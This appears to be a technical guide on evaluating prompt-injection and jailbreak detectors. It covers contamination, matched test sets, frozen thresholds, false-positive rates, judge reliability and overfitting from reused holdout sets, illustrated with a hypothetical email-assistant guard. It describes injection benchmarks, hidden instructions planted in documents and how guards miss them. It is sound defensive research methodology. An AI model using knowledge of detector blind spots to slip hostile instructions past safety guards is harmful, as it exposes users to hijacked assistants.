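Young's counts need checking first because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The missing 100 are probably JailbreakBench's benign prompts, because a breakdown by category contains only 510 benign prompts, which matches the 500 harmless chats plus the 10 new benign prompts. The breakdown also shows 401 and 299 prompts for two public jailbreak collections, while the source list shows 500 and 200. Both pairs add up to 700, so this error doesn't affect the overall comparison. But JailbreakBench's benign prompts were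 designed to resemble its harmful ones, so without them the test reveals less about false alarms.

The mix of prompts matters more, because accuracy counts both attacks and benign prompts. Attacks make up 93% of the new prompts (135 of 145) and 62% of the public ones (about 800 of 1,300). Young's other figures are enough to estimate each guard's detection rate for attacks alone, assuming that it handled the ten new benign prompts as well as it handled benign prompts in general. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates for new attacks could be off by about seven percentage points at most.

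| Guard | Fall in accuracy reported by Young, in points | Estimated detection of public attacks | Estimated detection of new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
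| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy falls by 26 points, but its detection rate barely falls, because it missed most attacks in both sets. For Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model, detection falls at least as much as accuracy.

Those drops could still come from the business and research settings of the new prompts. The kind of prompt has a large effect even among the public ones. For all the guards combined, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's categories of plain harmful requests, but 57% and 55% on the two jailbreak collections.

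Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One new prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety advice. It is in a category of boundary cases, where nearly all the errors Young counts are harmful prompts let through. In another prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop may want its assistant to resist that story, but there is no reason for a guard trained to block dangerous content to flag it. Young reports almost perfect agreement between the annotators who labelled the new prompts, so the labels are consistent, but a guard's maker may have had a different policy in mind.

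The best evidence for contamination is that the guards' detection rates fell by such different amounts. Qwen3Guard caught more of the public attacks than WildGuard and fewer of the new ones, although both flagged between 8% and 9% of benign prompts. If the new prompts were simply harder, the order would be more likely to stay the same. So Qwen3Guard probably has some advantage specific to public prompts. It could come from training on those prompts or similar ones, or from a narrower definition of harm that fits public benchmarks well. We can't tell from Young's results which of these is the cause.

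### Replacing a test with one of equal difficulty

A better control is a new test that matches the old one in everything except its age. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such a test for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that the field had used for almost a decade. They collected new images from the original source, the photo site Flickr, and from a similar period, then followed the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

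They split the difference between a model's error on the old test, L_S, and its error on the new one, L_S′, into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_D is what the model's error rate would be on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones, and L_D′ is the same for the new ones. The first part is the advantage from having adapted to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most, at the 95% confidence level.

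A single model's score can't separate the first two parts, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If researchers had been adapting their models to the old test for years, the later models' scores should have dropped the most on the new one. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better models' scores dropped slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

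But they had tried to match the difficulty by showing each image to crowd workers, recording the share who agreed with its label, and choosing new images with the same distribution of agreement as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why this failed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured agreement was partly luck. The new images came from a pool with many that fit their labels poorly, and some of those were chosen because they happened to score high.

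Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair ones that came up heads each time, the two piles look identical until you flip them again. The team measured agreement again with 40 workers per image and found that it averaged 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (plus or minus 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

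The same thing could easily happen with attacks. Suppose the email developer wants new attacks that work as often as BIPIA's, tries each candidate three times on the assistant and keeps those that succeed every time. Some of these will have succeeded partly by luck and will work less often than the first tries suggested. The developer should run the chosen attacks again and use only the new results to judge whether they work as often as BIPIA's.

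For language models, the best-known replacement set is GSM1k, which is modelled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write new ones that needed the same number of steps. The team discarded some problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k, leaving 1,205 problems.

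They then checked the match in three ways:

- People who had not written any problems looked at four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Another group solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.
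- Two language models whose training data predates GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. This is the release-date check turned into a test of difficulty, because neither model could have memorized the old problems. (Both are weak at mathematics, which limits what their scores reveal.)

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test, which tends to be higher if the model has trained on it. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop in score. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the team suspects that information about the solutions leaked in through another part of its training. So even a careful replacement set measures how inflated a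 score is without fully explaining the cause.

### Building a matched set for the email guard

The email developer could use this method for BIPIA's email attacks. A colleague would read three examples of each attack type and write new ones. A script would then insert the new attacks into comparable emails at the same positions, and other people could try to tell the old attacks from the new. Like any red-teamer, the colleague shouldn't see which attacks the guard catches.

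The check with older guards is harder to reproduce. In Liu's results, the two guards from 2023 caught 4.9% and 0.4% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false positive rate. A guard that misses nearly everything in both sets can't show whether one set is harder than the other. The developer needs a guard that predates the benchmark and catches a moderate share of its attacks, or can instead fine-tune a small classifier on data known to exclude the benchmark.

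Dekoninck and colleagues offer a way to manage with an imperfect match. They run a group of reference models on both tests and fit a curve, H, that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. The estimated contamination is

δ = S_old − H(S_new)

where S_old and S_new are the suspect model's scores. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test. Reference models at that level would get about 37% on the old one, but this model gets 72%, so δ is 35 points. The method needs enough reference models to fit the curve, and they used 20. It also needs scores on one test to predict scores on the other. Liu's guards fail that requirement for BIPIA and AgentDojo, where the rank correlation was 0.01, so AgentDojo can't stand in for a matched copy of BIPIA.

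Dekoninck and colleagues regard failure on reworded test items as the worst kind of contamination and failure on a different benchmark for the same task as by far the mildest. That order makes sense for detecting cheating, but someone choosing a guard may care more about the mildest kind, because real attacks will resemble a different benchmark more than a reworded one. PIGuard scored 95.1% on the unseen half of BIPIA, so it would probably do well on a matched copy, but it could still be a poor choice for an assistant that reads structured tool output. The email developer therefore also needs a test in the exact format the assistant passes to the guard, with attacks from a source the guard's maker did not use.

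## Fixing the threshold and measuring uncertainty

A developer can overfit to the test through the threshold even if the guard has never trained on a test example. Suppose the email developer runs the guard on the 300 outside attacks and some benign messages, tries every threshold and reports the one with the best result. That threshold suits the scores in this test. Scores on other mail will differ, so it will probably catch fewer attacks or flag more benign messages there.

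The remedy is to choose one threshold on development data, record it and apply it unchanged to every held-out source. This also matches how people use a guard, since nobody can retune it for an attack they haven't noticed yet. Published results often don't meet this standard. Liu, for example, set each guard's 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to score it, and acknowledged that this favours the guards.

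### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

*Gate AI* applies a single threshold to 16 public benchmarks containing 12,111 texts. The team picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flag at most 1% of the benign texts. At this threshold, the guard catches 95.4% of the attacks. The team evaluates its own guard, which it treats as a black box.

A common threshold lowers the score on some benchmarks. On the 125 texts from BIPIA, the guard's F1 is 80.2% at the common threshold and 91.9% at a threshold chosen for BIPIA alone. A vendor that tuned separately on each benchmark could report the higher number without improving its guard. The Gate AI team also reports some retuned scores, to compare its guard with competitors at equal false-positive rates. It warns that these scores are slightly too high because it used the same texts to choose the threshold and to measure the result. For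 competitors other than Lakera Guard, it leaves out the retuned score whenever retuning would make its own guard look worse.

According to one account in the paper, the team chose the common threshold on the same predictions it reports; according to another, the team chose it on separate validation data. If the first account is right, the 1% figure is not a held-out result, though choosing a single number on 12,111 texts leaves little room for overfitting. A bigger limitation is that the main results use an ordinary split, so the guard trained on other texts from every benchmark.

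The developer needs many benign messages to set a strict threshold. If the threshold flags 10 of the 1,000 benign development messages, the long-run false-positive rate on similar mail could plausibly be from 0.55% to 1.8%. If it flags 1 message out of 100, the range is 0.2% to 5.4%. The 100 clean emails that the developer took from BIPIA are therefore too few to set a 1% threshold. The developer should measure the false-positive rate on a separate set of benign mail and report it beside the detection rate.

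### Why a 1% false-positive rate can be too high

Attacks are rare in real mail, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 messages contain 100 attacks and 99,900 benign messages. A guard with 80% detection and 1% false positives flags 80 of the attacks and 999 of the benign messages. Only 80 of its 1,079 flags, or about 7%, are correct. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

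precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of messages that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be correct at 80% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

F1 hides this problem when the test contains many more attacks than real traffic does. Attacks make up about 73% of the Gate AI texts, calculated from one of the paper's control tests. The guard's F1 is 97.4% at the common threshold and 98.7% at a looser one that flags 4.2% of benign texts, so maximising F1 would mean choosing the looser threshold. In a mailbox with one attack per 1,000 messages, precision would be about 9% at the common threshold and 2% at the looser one.

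*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper's own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks and Prompt Guard caught 9.4%, though the paper's detector had an advantage because it was trained on the benchmark's training half. With one attack per 1,000 messages, about 40% of its flags would be correct, compared with 9% of Prompt Guard's. Confirming with 95% confidence that a guard's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign messages, even if the guard flags none of them.

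A guard that reads a long document in pieces has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into overlapping or adjacent windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. If each of N windows has a false-positive rate p, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document. The formula assumes that windows trigger false alarms independently, and neighbouring windows probably don't, so the real figure should be lower. The email developer can avoid the problem by measuring false positives on whole messages, quoted threads included.

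### Benign messages that look like attacks

A low false-positive rate on ordinary mail may not hold for messages that contain words common in attacks. NotInject's harmless prompts test this. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) built the set from words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three.

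In Li and Liu's 2024 tests on NotInject, a set of benign prompts, Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts and ProtectAI-v2 flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3%, but it caught only 28% of real attacks. Li and Liu describe 50% accuracy on NotInject as random guessing, which is misleading because a guard that never flagged anything would score 100%.

Li and Liu also trained a guard to avoid these errors. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and added the sentences to the training data. The guard's flag rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written the test sentences from the same instructions, so the training data and the test were closely related.

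Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that this kind of improvement may not carry over to text from other sources. When they added harmless lookalikes to the training data, their detectors almost stopped flagging similar lookalikes in the test but still flagged many harmless security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary held-out data but flagged about a third of these public prompts. They tried every threshold, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate false alarms in normal use.

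When a DeBERTa detector was trained five times with only the random seed changed, the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A frozen threshold therefore applies only to one trained version of a guard. After retraining, the developer has to choose a new threshold on development data.

Some newer guards do much better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0 and 4, respectively. The email developer should still write a similar test using wording common in email. Colleagues often ask each other to ignore a previous message or forward a thread, and people will soon turn off a guard that blocks those requests.

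### Frozen thresholds on unfamiliar attacks

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested ProtectAI-v2, two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general LLM prompted to act as a judge. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts from the Deepset dataset, then kept it for all the other data. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and the share of NotInject it flagged. The hijacks are instructions hidden in BIPIA's documents, such as a request to answer in emoji, that change the model's output without asking for anything harmful.

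| Detector | Deepset attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmful instructions in documents missed | Hijacks in documents missed | NotInject flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 2.9% |

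The missed attacks also got scores close to 0, which an application might take as strong evidence that the text is safe. Biswas measures this with severity, the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. High severity is partly guaranteed, because every missed attack scores below the threshold, and the thresholds for the three classifiers were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, so sending borderline cases to a person would catch few of them.

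Calibration error, a common check on a guard's scores, can fail to reveal this. It measures how far the scores are from the actual frequency of attacks. If a guard is well calibrated, 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 are attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on harmful instructions in documents, the error was 0.06 over all texts, which looks good, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The test had 778 benign texts and only 60 attacks, so the benign texts dominated the overall figure.

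A poor result at a frozen threshold can mean that the threshold is in the wrong place or that the guard can't separate attacks from benign text. The AUC helps distinguish the two. On hijacks, the Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.91 and flagged only 0.1% of clean documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks while keeping false alarms acceptable. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of BIPIA's clean documents, the guard missed 99.3% of the hijacks.

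After the first kind of failure, the email developer may choose a new threshold using documents like the ones that caused it. The developer then needs to test that threshold on another source.

### Two intervals for the same 60%

With the threshold fixed, the guard catches 180 of the 300 outside attacks. If the developer treats the 300 prompts as a random sample, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true detection rate:

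(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 300 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 54% to 65%. It estimates how well the guard would do on new prompts from the same six families in the same mix.

Attackers may use other families, and the six rates of 96%, 90%, 80%, 58%, 26% and 10% show how much that could matter. To estimate the average over families in general, the developer can treat each family as one observation. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation s is 35.4 points. With k = 6 families, the t interval is

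mean ± t × s/√k = 60 ± 2.57 × 35.4/√6

or roughly 23% to 97%. This interval is only a rough guide because it assumes that the six families are a random sample of all families and that their rates follow something like a bell curve. Published families are hardly a random sample, and families from the same benchmark may resemble each other. It still gives a better idea than the first interval of how little six families reveal about a seventh.

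With 5,000 prompts per family and the same rates, the first interval would extend less than one point either side of 60%, but the second would barely change. With 24 families and the same spread between them, the second would narrow to about 15 points either side. A developer with time to collect more attacks should therefore usually look for more families.

Many published confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The Gate AI intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test results and records how much the score varies. Each sample contains the same number of texts from every benchmark, so the intervals don't cover how much the score might change on an unfamiliar benchmark.

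Because attackers may favour the weakest family, the developer should report its score beside the mean. Here the guard caught 5 attacks out of 50, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 21%. The lowest score can be partly due to chance. If the true catch rate were 90% for all six families, the lowest of the six scores would average about 85%. Chance can't explain a score of 10%, but it could easily explain a small gap between the worst family and the rest.

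A perfect score still leaves uncertainty about the miss rate. Suppose the guard had caught all 50 attacks in one family. A guard with a true miss rate of 5.8% would do this about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ is about 0.05, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 5.8%. To bring that limit below 1%, the developer would need 299 attacks without a miss. These figures assume that the attacks are independent. If the 50 came from five templates and the guard always treated attacks from the same template alike, there would be only five independent observations and the limit would be 45%.

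### Small tests and unreliable judges

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that many comparisons between models or defences use too few prompts. Most public sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500. With 75 successes in 150 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and it accounts only for the variation expected from sampling other prompts of the same kind.

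Beyer and colleagues recalculated part of a comparison between two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using scores they estimated from a published chart. On 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, o1 answered 232 appropriately and Claude answered 222. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time. Beyer and colleagues didn't dispute the original study's overall conclusion, which was also based on larger private tests.

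Their calculation treats the two results as if they came from different prompts. When two guards face the same attacks, the developer can compare them better by counting the attacks that only one of them catches. Suppose a new version catches 189 of the 300 attacks and the old one catches 180. If the new version catches nine extra attacks and misses none that the old one caught, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). If it gains 34 and loses 25, the net gain is the same but could easily be due to chance. Either calculation is valid for one planned comparison, but the risk of a false result grows if the developer checks results on the same test repeatedly.

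Researchers can measure the detection rate without judging any responses, because each input already has a label. To measure how many attacks succeed against the model behind the guard, they have to judge its responses, and they usually leave that to an automated judge. In the same comparison of o1 and Claude, an automated judge rated o1 safer on 313 harmful prompts, by 87.5% to 78.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated the models at 92% and 90%, a gap that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge was harsher on Claude than on o1, so a larger test with the same judge would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

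Judges also disagree. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A specialised classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general LLMs found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. On the same data, the classifier would report about 117 successful attacks for every 100 real ones, and the least sensitive LLM would report six or seven.

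The errors may be worse on responses to new attacks or from models with new defences, because judges have seen little similar text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that in a human audit under such conditions, judges did no better on average than a coin flip. Even with a good judge, repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of safe responses harmful, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

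Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. If the judge is wrong on 10 of them, its error rate is probably between 5% and 17%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the judge can't support a claimed difference of two percentage points. The email developer can often do without a judge by giving the assistant a test mailbox and using a program to check whether the assistant forwarded the private thread.

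## How many times a held-out set can be used

The intervals around the email guard's 60% catch rate assume that its developer knew nothing about the held-out set while building it. That is true for the first run, but afterwards the developer knows that the guard caught 180 of the 300 outside attacks, and this result may influence every later version. Repeatedly reusing a held-out set gradually turns it into development data, even if nobody reads the attacks in it.

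### What a pass or a fail gives away

Even if a test runner reports only "pass" or "fail", a developer can learn enough from repeated submissions to inflate a guard's score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition that also works on a guard test. Suppose the test has 150 attacks and 150 benign messages, and a guard passes if it gets at least half of them right. The developer submits 32 worthless guards, each of which flags or allows a message according to an arbitrary calculation on its text. About half of them pass by luck. The developer keeps these and combines them into one guard that decides each message by majority vote. Each is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines their small advantages. On average, the combined guard gets about 57% of the test right, but only 50% of any other set of messages.

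Developers routinely keep the changes to a guard that pass a held-out test and drop the ones that fail, but some changes pass by luck. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated this kind of selection using 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label set by coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept each column whose correlation with the label was large enough in both the training data and the held-out data, and had the same sign in both. The analyst then built a classifier from the 500 strongest of these columns. It scored over 63% on the same 10,000 held-out examples used to choose the columns.

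### Two ways to reveal less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, which lets the analyst query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm computes each classifier's score on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the tolerance, which makes it hard to infer the held-out score from the point at which the answers change. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering. In the simulation, it prevented the false 63% score.

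This design suits data in which the training and held-out examples come from the same source. The email guard scores 99% on the developer's own attacks and 60% on other people's, so the gap would far exceed the tolerance every time, and every question would use up budget. The guarantee also holds if the estimate that Thresholdout checks comes from somewhere other than the training data, so the developer could submit a prediction, such as the last version's held-out score, and use up budget only when the prediction is far from the current held-out score.

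Blum and Hardt's Ladder method releases a new score only if it beats the best score so far by some margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the developer can't tell a slightly better version from a worse one. In one variant, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two versions, compared example by example. Blum and Hardt tried the voting trick on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

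The margin is fairly lenient. A new version of the email guard might catch 34 attacks that the old version missed and miss 25 that the old version caught, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its score would rise by 3 points and the margin would be 2.6 points, so the Ladder would release the new score. Blum and Hardt acknowledge that their test is mainly a heuristic. A cautious developer could require a rise of two standard errors.

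Neither method has a useful guarantee for a test this small. Even with a budget of one, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.2 million held-out examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 10 points across 32 versions. The Ladder's theorem, applied to 32 versions and 300 attacks, allows an error of about 47 points. Both are worst-case results, and Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation. The email developer can still adopt the habit of releasing a number only when it has changed by more than chance would explain.

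### A test runner that asks for new data

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that limits the reuse of a test set in continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing each change to a program. Users write a condition that every new model must meet. The condition can refer to the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions on which they differ. For example, the new model might have to be two points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of one point, and differ from it on fewer than 10% of predictions. Users also state how reliable the answers must be and how many versions they want to test. The system then calculates how many test examples they must supply.

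Measured accuracy is uncertain, so a condition can turn out true, false or unknown. Users decide in advance whether to count "unknown" as a fail, which keeps out bad versions, or as a pass, which avoids rejecting good ones. A developer who cares most about not releasing a weaker guard should count it as a fail.

Renggli and colleagues distinguish an integration team, which supplies the test set and sets the requirements, from a development team, which submits the models. They admit that in practice the two teams can be identical. Whether that matters depends on which of three feedback modes the users choose:

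- **Full:** the developers learn immediately whether each version passed.
- **None:** the system accepts every version and emails the real result to an address that the developers can't read.
- **First change:** the developers learn each result immediately, but the first pass ends the use of that test set.

Someone working alone can use the full and first-change modes as they are, but the no-feedback mode requires sending the results to another person's mailbox.

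The system also counts how many times the users have run each test set. When the count reaches the agreed number, or after the first pass in first-change mode, it sends an alarm that a new set is needed. The developers can then read the old set and tune on it.

### Where the sample sizes come from

The calculation starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a score is likely to stray from the truth. Suppose a guard runs on n independently drawn attacks that had no influence on it. The probability that its score is more than ε above its true detection rate is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the developer will accept, and solving for n gives

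n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Now suppose a colleague receives the results for H versions and the developer receives none. The results can't influence the versions, so there are H guards, and any of their scores might be too high. If each gets a risk of δ/H, the total risk is at most δ, and

n = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²)

If the developer sees a pass or fail after each version, the second version can depend on the first answer. There are then two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on, or just under 2ᴴ guards in all. The developer will submit only H of them, but which ones depends on the test itself, so the calculation has to divide the risk among them all:

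n = ln(2ᴴ/δ) / (2ε²) = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

This holds however cleverly the developer responds to the answers, as long as the answers are all the developer learns about the test. It no longer applies once someone reads a missed attack.

In first-change mode, every answer before the last is a fail, so only one history is possible at each step and the formula for hidden results applies. The developer gets feedback without needing more examples, but may lose the set after one or two runs.

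Renggli and colleagues give the example of 32 revealed results with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001. The formula gives (32 × 0.693 + 9.21) / 0.005, or 6,279 examples, compared with 2,536 if the results stay hidden. Reducing the margin from five points to one raises the number of examples required for 32 revealed results to about 157,000.

They consider 30,000 to 60,000 examples a month practical because two to four engineers could label that many in a day at two seconds each. That may be true of photographs or customer messages, which already exist and only need labels. Attacks are much scarcer because somebody has to invent them.

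Comparing two models takes fewer examples when the models are similar. If the new model changes at most 10% of predictions, ease.ml/ci needs about 67,000 examples, instead of about 642,000, to compare 32 versions to within one point and reveal the results. In a trial on eight successive models from a competition to detect emotions in messages, the 5,509 available test examples were enough, while the basic method would have needed 44,268. The system kept the seventh model, although the developer would have wanted the eighth accepted. The test accuracies supported keeping the seventh. Successive versions of a guard should allow a similar reduction in test examples.

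### What 300 attacks can support

For the 300 outside attacks and a 5% risk of error, the same counting gives the margins below. Each margin is how much too high a score might be.

| What the developer learns | Possible guards | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| The result for one finished guard | 1 | 7 |
| Nothing, while a colleague receives 32 results | 32 | 10 |
| A pass or fail for each of 32 versions | About 4.3 billion | 20 |
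| The exact number caught by each of five versions | About 8.2 billion | 21 |
| The number caught in each of six families, followed by one revised version | About 18 billion | 21 |

After 32 pass/fail answers, a score of 60% guarantees only that the true rate is at least about 40%. Exact totals use up the set much faster, because a total out of 300 has 301 possible values and a pass/fail answer has two. Separate totals for each attack family use it up faster still, so a developer who asks for them should treat the set as nearly used up. These are worst cases, which assume the developer can exploit every possible answer, and an ordinary developer would weaken the test less.

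In another respect the margins are too optimistic. The formulas assume that the held-out attacks are drawn independently from those the guard will face, but attacks from one family are not independent. In the extreme case, where the guard treats all 50 attacks in a family alike, the 300 attacks amount to six observations, and the margin for a single look is 50 points. Like the interval of 54% to 65%, the margins in the table apply only to new attacks from the same six families.

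*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) addresses the related problem of how to tell when developers have overfitted to the development set. Developers can read all of their development data. The system encrypts the test set, and only the people who label the examples can decrypt it. For each new model, developers learn the approximate gap between its scores on the two sets, usually as one of a few bands. A wide gap means they need to collect new development data.

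Testing ten models to within one point at 99% confidence takes about 380,000 examples if each model gets a fresh test set. If the models share one test set, it takes about 108,000 when the system reports one of five bands and about 66,000 when it reports only the widest gap so far. As with ease.ml/ci, the developers get the old test set after the agreed number of runs.

Two of the system's assumptions are hard for a lone guard developer to meet. The labelers must not tell the developers what is in the test, which is impossible if one person does both jobs. The kind of data must also stay the same over time, but attackers change their methods.

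### Why reuse did so little harm elsewhere

Researchers have reused some test sets for years with little sign of overfitting. When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on a new set of images, the ranking of models barely changed, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The figure was 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that they expected people to have tuned on even more. Overfitting to the old tests should have made both figures less than 1.

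Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner comparison because contestants see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two sets of scores across more than a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which they call somewhat surprising.

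Some of the likely explanations also apply to guards. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This similarity reduces the risk from testing many models, and successive versions of one person's guard are probably at least as similar. As another explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder.

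The email developer's test set has only 300 examples, while ImageNet's has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's could be used to test 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, before the risk of any score being off by more than a percentage point reached 5%. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which proposes a way to estimate this kind of overfitting, expresses little concern about models fixed in advance because machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 examples.

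ImageNet also has 1,000 possible labels, while a guard usually has two. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a reused test is harder to overfit when there are many classes. Its own experiments on automatically tuning models' settings found overtuning in about 40% of runs.

The most important difference is that a guard's author can write a rule for a single string, while an ImageNet researcher's change to a model's design or training affects its answers on many images at once. Suppose the email developer takes 40 suspicious phrases from public lists, adds a rule for each in turn and keeps the rules that raise the score. If 12 of them each catch one more attack, the score rises from 180 to 192, which is 64% of the attacks. Some of that gain may be real, since phrases on public lists turn up in attacks, but an attacker can avoid all 12 rules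 by rewording a sentence. Pass/fail results would help this developer much less, because catching one more attack rarely turns a fail into a pass.

Kaggle's final test sets also contain the same kind of data as the public ones. The study is therefore good evidence that reuse did little to distort scores on similar data, but it doesn't cover new attack families. The two studies suggest that a developer who retrains a classifier and occasionally asks for a pass or fail needn't worry much about reuse, but they offer little reassurance to one who adds narrow rules and sees exact totals.

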